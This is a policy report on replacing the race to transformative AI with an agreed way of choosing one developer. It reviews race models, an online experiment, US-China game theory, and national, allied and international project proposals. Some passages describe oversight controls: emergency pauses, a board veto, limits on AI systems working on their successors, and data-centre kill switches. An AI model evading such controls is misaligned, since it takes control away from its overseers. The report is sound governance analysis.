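# Choosing the developer of transformative AI without a race

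## What would it mean to choose the developer?

Choosing the developer of transformative AI would mean deciding, before anyone has built it, which company, government or joint project may do so, while everyone else holds back. Nobody has made this decision. Companies in the United States and China are working towards the technology at the same time, and as things stand the developer will be whoever gets there first. Societies have other ways to choose one of several claimants, such as appointments, exams, votes, lotteries and auctions. Any of these could in principle replace the race, but this would be difficult because the losers would have to stop developing the technology.

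### Transformative AI and the race for it

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), written for the US grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. A more detailed version of the definition lists three kinds of system, any one of which would probably qualify. The first could do everything human scientists do in developing some further technology that transforms society. The second could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The third is a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is powerful enough to change society on that scale.

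This definition sets a far higher bar than everyday talk of AI "transforming" business. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. According to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), even the mass surveillance already possible by then fell well short of it.

In another respect, the bar for transformative AI is lower than the bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. A system that enormously speeds up a few important sciences but has little use elsewhere would be transformative without being AGI. If the rules for the losing firms ban only AGI, one of them could lawfully build a narrower system that still transforms society.

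In this report, a race is a contest in which rivals develop a technology at the same time and the first to finish takes most of the prize. Many technologies never produced one. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity: Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power between countries did not change, and today every developed country has electricity. If AI follows the same pattern, it matters little who builds it first, and there is not much reason to choose the developer. The case for choosing depends on the belief that building it early brings a large and lasting advantage. Astral Codex Ten accepts the comparison with electricity only if AI is a "normal" transformative technology, and people who fear a race doubt that it is.

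A race also selects a developer. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the standard model in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each firm has a level of capability, which represents how fast it could progress with its talent and money if it took no precautions. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A firm's score rises with its capability and falls with its safety, because precautions slow it down. The firm with the highest score wins, so of two equally capable firms, the one that takes fewer precautions wins. The winner's safety level is then the probability that it avoids disaster.

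In the model, before anyone knows which firms are more capable, each firm has the same chance of winning the race as it would in a fair draw, averaged over the possible levels of capability. The firms give up precautions to compete, but on average this does not improve any firm's chance of winning.

### Six procedures

A selection procedure is any rule, agreed in advance, that decides who may develop transformative AI. The race does the deciding without the agreement. The main alternatives are these:

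- An authority names one project, the designated developer, and bars all others from the same work.
- Evaluators test the candidates, chiefly for safety, and the one they rank highest goes ahead.
- Voters choose, whether the voters are citizens, legislators, states or the candidates themselves.
- The parties draw lots, with equal chances or in a weighted lottery, where the chances are unequal and everyone has agreed to them beforehand.
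- An auctioneer sells the right to develop to the highest bidder, under an agreement about who receives the money.
- A developer steps aside for a rival that is further ahead or more careful, perhaps in return for a share of the gains.

Designers can combine them. Evaluators could exclude the reckless candidates, for instance, and leave the choice among the rest to a lottery.

### Six ideas for judging them

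Most of the theory comes from economics, and the ideas are easier to see in small cases.

Social choice is the theory of turning many people's preferences into one decision. Suppose nine colleagues are choosing one lunch to share. Four prefer curry, three pizza and two sushi, and the five who don't prefer curry like it least. If the option with the most first choices wins, they eat curry. If they hold a run-off between the top two options, the sushi lovers switch to pizza, which wins five to four. Their preferences are the same in both cases, so the rule determines the result. Candidates to develop transformative AI would therefore have good reason to fight as hard over the rule for choosing among them as over the result.

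A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences. The first rule in the lunch example is not strategy-proof, because the two sushi lovers can avoid the curry by claiming to want pizza. If the colleagues instead write their choices on slips and draw one from a hat, nobody gains by lying, but all nine may end up eating what only two of them wanted.

Mechanism design is the theory of writing rules that produce the desired result when participants act in their own interest. For example, a parent with one cake and two greedy children can let one child cut and the other choose. The first child cuts evenly out of self-interest, so the parent doesn't need to know how much either child wants. A basic theorem of the field, the revelation principle, shows that for any rule under which participants lie to their advantage, another rule produces the same result with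 everyone telling the truth. The theorem assumes a designer who will apply the rule as written, but rival states have no one in that role.

An externality is a gain or loss that one party's action imposes on others. A driver who joins a crowded motorway considers their own delay but not the delay they add for everyone behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes AI labs in the same position. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra danger its speed creates. In Gan's illustrative numbers, three racing labs cover in 18 months what would take 69 months under a common rule. Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm done to others. Kapelko (2026) designs one for AI labs in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*.

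Kapelko's scheme also illustrates a participation constraint, the condition that each party does at least as well by joining a procedure as by staying out. For example, someone who can drive to work alone in twenty minutes will not join a car pool that takes forty. In the scheme, a matchmaker pairs labs that could profit from sharing data and computing power, charges them a fee, and spends the money on AI safety research. A pair will use the matchmaker only if the fee is less than both their joint gain and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. Suppose the joint gain is 100, the fee is 20, and arranging the deal privately would cost 40. If the labs split what remains equally, each nets 40 through the matchmaker, 30 through a private deal, and nothing without a deal, so both use the matchmaker.

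Kapelko's working hypothesis is that large labs would easily meet these conditions. They might, but in that scheme every lab keeps developing. A selection procedure requires all but one of the candidates to give up the prize, and the compensation has to cover that loss. For some parties, no compensation may be enough. The model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* includes a parameter for "enmity", which measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. A party that considers the two almost equally bad will find few procedures worth joining.

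The last idea is the commitment problem, in which a deal that everyone prefers fails because someone will later gain by breaking it. Suppose two flatmates would both like one of them to do all the cleaning in June and the other to do it all in July. If the second is free to move out on the first of July, the first will not clean in June. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) finds the same weakness in agreements between states to restrain AI, since a state cannot credibly promise to forgo a military advantage that its adversary might seize. The chosen developer faces a similar problem. It may promise the losers a share of the benefits, but by the time the share is due, it will be the strongest party and could break its promise.

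### Five tests

These ideas lead to five questions to put to every procedure, each of which some otherwise attractive procedure may fail:

1. Does it pick a safe developer?
2. Do candidates gain by lying, whether about their safety, their progress or what the right is worth to them?
3. Does each party do better inside the procedure than outside it?
4. Can anyone enforce the result, against a loser that carries on in secret and against a winner that breaks its word?
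5. Will people accept it, including the great majority who are not candidates and will live with the outcome?

Any procedure has to beat the race, so we apply these criteria to the race first. It is a poor way to find a safe developer, for the reason Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave. It leaves room for bluffing, since a lab may exaggerate its progress to discourage rivals. Nobody asked the public about it. But the race does better on enforcement than any of the six alternatives, because its result takes effect without any loser having to obey a decision. It also has no participation constraint, because there is nothing to join. A group that replaces the race with a lottery or a vote loses both advantages and has to make up for them somehow.

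### The candidates in December 2026

The strongest candidates are American companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all develop advanced models, and Nvidia makes the chips that much of the industry uses.

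Estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026 fall within Epoch AI's range. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing office for AI, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that Chinese company's June model as comparable to one OpenAI had released the previous December, a lag of six months. Later that month, another Chinese firm, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 and claimed that it performs about as well as the best models available from US firms. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the think tank's Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model. By September, the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap and that both countries were still racing while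 voicing worries about the risks.

These comparisons need some care because they mostly cover released models, and the lag between those may differ from the lag between models that companies keep to themselves. Developers' own claims are weaker evidence. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But in an unpublished CAISI test, in which a model rewrites software in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the hidden checks and Opus 4.8 passed 61%. Z.ai may well have reported its results honestly, since it was citing other tests. But little depended on its ranking, whereas a ranking would decide who could develop transformative AI if that right went to the top-ranked candidate.

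The developer could also be a government or a project that does not exist yet. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They oppose it and favour an international halt. MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, outlines a developer that several countries would set up together. *The Tragedy of Productivity* considers a single global project, which would end the race because it would have no competitors, but warns that it could also make one group's power permanent.

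No procedure for choosing among these candidates is in force. The closest thing to a common rule in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the six American companies named above signed on September 29, 2026. It is a one-page pact that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, and President Trump described it as "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Gan notes that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop. All six may continue as before if they submit to the audits.

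### Firms under one government, states under none

Choosing among firms in one country differs from choosing among states because a government can write a procedure into law, license one firm, shut down the others' work and have the courts hold the winner to its promises. The firms have to accept the result even if they object to it.

No court stands above states in that way. The International Court of Justice decides disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police. Kapelko raises the same objection to earlier proposals for calming the race, which need an enforcer with the power to coerce when there is no global sovereign. An agreement among states therefore has to be worth keeping for each of them at every stage, or else the others must be able to catch a cheat and respond in time. How much time they have depends on the breakout time, which is how long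 the cheat needs to reach the forbidden capability. They would mostly watch compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI), which is harder to hide than people writing software.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether Western countries should merge their efforts, but answering that question would not resolve the competition between the West and China. If the US government picked one American firm, the domestic race would end, but the international race would continue with that firm competing for the US.

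The relevant writing is scattered across several fields. Economists have long studied patent races, auctions and voting, usually in settings with a court or a regulator. Scholars of international relations have extensively studied agreements that nobody can enforce, mostly on weapons or trade. People in AI governance have written the proposals for single projects, often as working notes. MacAskill presents the sketch of an international project as work in progress, and Forethought labels its piece a rough research note. Work that joins two of these fields tends not to address how to select one developer. Kapelko applies mechanism design to the AI race but keeps every lab in it, and Gan compares racing with a common speed limit under which all the labs continue. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions, including how a US National Project could bring in the domestic and foreign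 projects it would replace.

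## What does a race cost?

Nobody has finished a race to transformative AI, so estimates of the harm it does come from models and one experiment in which people acted as rival companies. The modellers agree that competition makes developers less careful, but not on how much, or on whether one developer can help by slowing down alone.

### Why rivals cut safety

The standard model, introduced above, comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). A team's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

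Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, differences in skill outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting corners, but the team that cuts the most corners wins if μ is small.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own, and that all n teams have the same safety level, s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth enmity times safety, or es, so the team's expected gain is εes/μ. But in the one-in-n case where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. A team benefits from cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 1, both end up at a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster.

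Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

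More teams and more enmity between them generally raise the risk here. But if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut back on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

When all capabilities are public, the leader only has to cut safety enough to deter the runner-up from trying to overtake it. Its safety level then equals its lead divided by enmity. At full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 has a safety level of only 0.2 and an 80% chance of causing a disaster. Evaluators could therefore make a close race more dangerous by publishing a ranking of candidates before anyone is bound to stop.

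Sharing the prize, by contrast, reduces enmity. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, the winner gives part of its profits to good causes. If it gives away half, and all the firms value those causes as much as their own profits, they compete as though enmity had halved. For two firms that know each other's capabilities, this is the drop from 67% to 42% in the table.

### What the 2026 models add

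Teams in the 2013 model choose how careful to be, but the model doesn't include time or limits on resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an interview with the University of Chicago's policy school, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can take more precautions. A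 chosen developer that took over the losers' chips might therefore be both faster and safer than before.

Gan models the speed of development numerically over a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab always spends 5% of its compute on safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up and makes every later stage less dangerous, so a slower lab reaches each stage better prepared, although it also spends longer there.

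| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for all the labs, at the level that maximises their joint returns. That share is 0.06% of compute, which is close to a ban on capability research. The labs still finish within six years because their stock of compute doubles every six months.

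The gap between 50% and 0.06% comes from what a lab demands in return for waiting. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the accumulated danger by 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly rate at which the labs discount future income. A racing lab demands 8.3 points. Gan's formula for this threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r the discount rate, κ the strength with which a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, the 8.3 points break down as follows:

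- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, as it does under the common rule.
- The shared hazard adds 0.5, because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
- The contest for the prize adds 7.5, because a lab that waits gives its rivals better odds.

The share of the harm due to the contest depends on whether one first removes the contest or the labs' disregard for part of the danger they create. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the labs instead count all the danger they create but still compete for the prize, risk falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. Gan's average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a lab that ignores most of the danger is freer to compete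 for the prize.

One lab slowing down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule for all labs. If a single lab drops to 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and risk falls only to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about credible promises to go slowly, which in their model lead competitors to slow down too and can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the rivals also slow down in this case, but only slightly, and with a smaller prize they would respond to a modest cut by speeding up.

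Extra safety work without a limit on speed has a similar weakness. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs offset some of the added protection by racing harder, and risk falls to 54%. The White House accord requires audits but doesn't limit speed, so it could at best reduce risk through extra safety work.

Open publication does better, at least in its ideal form. If every lab publishes each capability finding immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also moves every other lab forward, so each bears the full danger of its own work, and all of them slow to the common-rule pace. This doesn't contradict Armstrong's 2013 result about information, which concerns teams learning who is ahead, because in Gan's model publication stops any lab from being ahead. In practice, labs publish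 late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The contest's large share of the 8.3 points results mostly from this choice.

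With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule reduces the risk to about 4%, so the race adds 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest's average share of that gap drops to 44%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest yields the assumed 50%, because discounting and the shared hazard alone push labs past it. The starting risk could plausibly be that low. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5 to 10%, although a model that assumes a full-speed takeoff should start somewhat higher.

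The fit also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months still spend the maximum of 95% on capability research, so the direction of the result is more robust than its size.

### An experiment on falling behind

Models assume that people respond to incentives in a certain way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people raced online in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, far more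 than anyone could earn in a round.

Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds the player had played Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people facing a 90% maximum would play more safely than people facing a 60% maximum. They found no significant difference. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

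Players were, however, more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, being further ahead made a player less likely to switch to Unsafe, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. All these patterns come from exploratory analysis after the original predictions had failed, so they need replication.

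In the experiment, a risky choice endangered only the player who made it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and bystanders. Every participant was in a race, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have behaved without one. Still, it suggests that penalties alone may not restrain a developer who sees a rival cutting corners.

### Two countries and the case for racing

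The harm a race does to states depends heavily on what each expects the other to do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x, below one half, of being first.

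Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is a quarter. If both countries hold back, each can expect 60. If the danger lowers each country's expected value by 10, a country that accelerates alone can expect 70 and its rival 30, while two that accelerate can expect 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet when both accelerate, each ends up with 10 less than if both had held back.

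If the danger reduces each country's payoff by 30 instead, accelerating alone yields only 50, and each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate too, because it would get 30 by doing so and only 10 by holding back. Abraham and her colleagues call this a coordination game. It arises when c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating alone before subtracting the danger.

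In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and countries do reasonably well under restraint in the meantime. The prospect of future punishment deters countries less as AGI gets closer, which is a reason to settle on a procedure early.

Supporters of racing accept much of this and think their country should race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the case for racing in *Against racing to AGI* before replying to it. Whoever controls AGI first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate everyone else, and an authoritarian government could use it to entrench its rule worldwide. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that democracies need to get there first. Earlier AGI would also mean earlier cures and faster growth.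 And safety researchers may need more capable systems to study and to help with their work, in which case slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

These are serious arguments. If a reckless or tyrannical rival will race regardless, a careful developer that steps back may only let that rival win. The delay under Gan's common rule is also long, at 51 months, and the model leaves out what customers and patients would lose by waiting.

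In reply, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interests. Making AI do what its designers intend would not prevent misuse, a preventive war by the losing side, or a gradual transfer of power to machines. Laws and institutions take time to adapt, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems. Domination may also require a large lead, which a rival could erase by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre.

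They express the argument as a series of changes to one country's payoffs. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings gains of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

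The added danger alone doesn't change what a self-interested country should do, because the payoff from racing alone is still 4, against 3 for holding back when the rival does too. Doubts about domination make these payoffs equal, but racing is still never worse than holding back. Only the gains from cooperation give a country a positive reason to hold back, and those gains depend on the rival keeping its agreements. Even then, racing is the better response to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race. They argue that a country can never be certain of this, partly because its own restraint makes the rival less likely to race.

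In 2025 they thought no true race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and talent still moved between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still see little sign that China is determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They add a simpler objection to the American case for racing, which is that the United States might lose.

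### What choosing a developer could save

In the 2013 model, a team without rivals has no reason to give up any safety, so choosing one developer removes all the risk. This follows from the assumption that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough.

Gan's model gives a less generous estimate. With only one lab in the formula, there is no contest and no uncounted danger, and the lab will accept a month's delay if it reduces risk by at least 0.25 percentage points, the same threshold as under the common rule. A selection procedure could then reduce risk by at most 69 percentage points, or 21 if the race starts at 25%. A binding speed limit would reduce risk just as much with all three labs still working. The case for choosing a developer therefore depends partly on whether it is easier to make rivals stop than to make all the labs slow down.

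The full reduction in risk also requires every rival to stop. If the United States chose one developer and China carried on, the closest of Gan's cases would be the two-lab race, which has a 53% risk. The comparison is rough because Gan's two labs are equally strong and operate in one country.

Most of the saving comes from a long delay, and choosing a developer doesn't guarantee one. If the common rule can add no more than 12 months, it saves 28 of the 69 points. The other 41 depend on the developer being willing to wait for years after its rivals have dropped out. A government in a hurry, or investors who want their money back, could easily press it to go faster. Even a patient company would weigh only its own losses in a catastrophe. To secure these savings, the procedure would have to include a limit on speed.

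The limit may have to start before the developer is chosen. If the right to develop goes to whichever candidate is furthest ahead on a given date, the candidates will race until that date.

Even without a speed limit, a selection procedure could also help by favouring a developer that is more careful or more accountable than the likely winner of a race. That is much of what supporters of racing want from an American victory. None of these models includes this benefit, because their developers differ at most in capability, not in what they would do after winning.

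## Who has proposed a designated developer, and how would it be chosen?

An authority that names one developer and bars the rest can end the race only among the companies and countries it controls. The main proposals give this power to the US government, to an alliance of democracies, to the United States and China together, or to a body representing the whole world. They contain some detail on how the authority would oversee the developer but much less on which company or team should do the work, even though that choice largely determines whether the developer is more careful than the winner of a race would have been.

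### A US national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development. The idea has some official support from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Such a programme would aim to beat China. The comparison with the wartime atomic bomb programme has critics, including Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

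The government might not need to nationalise any company. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and can control the distribution of the materials, services and facilities involved. If the government used the Act to take most of the country's computing power for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the law allows this, but notes disagreement about whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

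Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise development, and instead recommends seven safety features in case it does:

- Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the compute behind a model grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a dangerous capability from an agreed list.
- Both staff and leaders can call an emergency pause, and each new stage of development requires a positive case that it is safe.
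- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, can refuse to let the project train a new model or give a model wider permissions.
- Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, while a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- A geopolitics division tracks foreign projects and plans for crises such as theft of the model, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
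- A research group develops ways to verify international agreements that limit AI.
- A plan for automated research sets limits on what AI systems may do when they work on their own successors.

For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US intelligence channel set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

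The power to pause is especially valuable because most of the risk reduction in Gan's model comes from delay. But none of the seven features would help a government decide between, say, OpenAI and Anthropic. The government could require all seven, so that only a company that accepted the board's veto could be a candidate. With so much at stake, though, every company would probably accept the requirements on paper.

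### What Washington has done so far

In late 2026 the US government became much more involved in AI development, but its measures apply to several companies at once. On October 4, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its purpose is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the national intelligence director, chairs it alongside the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. It has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), so it could not by itself bar a company from developing AI.

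The charter the task force adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. The task force is also setting up a system for labs to give early warning of hacks and other incidents. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

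The task force has since begun to put the September accord into practice. In December the six companies that signed it agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). All six have the same deadlines, and the arrangement gives none of them a privileged position. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

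The administration has intervened more forcefully after companies have finished their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July it was dictating which companies could have access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This restricts who can use a model, but the developer can keep building the next one.

Congress is considering something similar. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime, and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require a licence for each advanced model before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow. This resembles the speed limit in Gan's model, but it would not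 require choosing a single developer. However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, the time the three racing labs in Gan's model take to complete the takeoff.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump was open in June to the government owning part of the AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants full public ownership. A government with a minority stake in each of several rivals would profit whichever one won, but the rivals would still be racing. If it owned them all outright, it could merge them or close all but one, in which case it would have to choose which to keep.

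The Genesis Mission Consortium, a hub for work on an agreed set of challenges, is the closest thing to a joint national effort. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have pledged it $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Rivals can evidently support a common project that does not require them to stop competing.

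### An alliance that starts with a pilot

A national project would leave America's allies dependent on US decisions. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies instead form a partnership with companies to train frontier models. Belfield argues that the partnership could be more legitimate, secure, safe and peaceful than a project run by a technology giant or a single state, and less adversarial and less prone to misuse.

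Countries and companies would join largely to get chips. Frontier training requires enormous numbers of them, and only one to three companies can perform many of the steps in the supply chain. Governments that control those steps could refuse to supply anyone who trained frontier models outside the agreed rules. Belfield acknowledges that this leverage would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for compute, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

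The partnership would develop in five phases. The governments would agree on a pilot, run it, increase their investment based on the results, merge the remaining projects into the partnership, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. A pilot lets governments learn whether a company is a trustworthy partner before giving it a monopoly. But the other projects continue until the fourth phase, so the race continues too. Belfield expects institutions like these to take years or even decades to build.

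None of the five phases is a contest between companies. The choice of developer would presumably come in the first phase, when the stakes look small, and could easily become permanent. By the time governments were ready to spend large sums, the company that ran the pilot would have the experience, security clearances and working relationships. Candidates that understood this would compete as hard for the pilot as for the whole project.

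### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes the same kind of developer as MacAskill's outline, but is more specific and includes a draft treaty in plain English. The developer would be called "Intelsat for AGI", after Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964 on which it would be modelled.

Nine countries would be founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. China, other countries and large companies could join later.

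Members would have to give up most independent work at the frontier. The proposal's summary describes a ban on all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty would let a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations if the project approved and could verify that the model could not automate much of AI research. That threshold is about 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by Belfield's figure. The companies not chosen could therefore stay in business with smaller models, or with large ones built for other purposes. This makes the ban easier for them to accept, but it also leaves room for a system that transforms one important science without automating AI research, unless the project separately refuses to approve it.

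The main danger inside the project is that the United States, which would host half of the data centres, takes everything once AGI exists. Forethought suggests two safeguards against this version of the commitment problem. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

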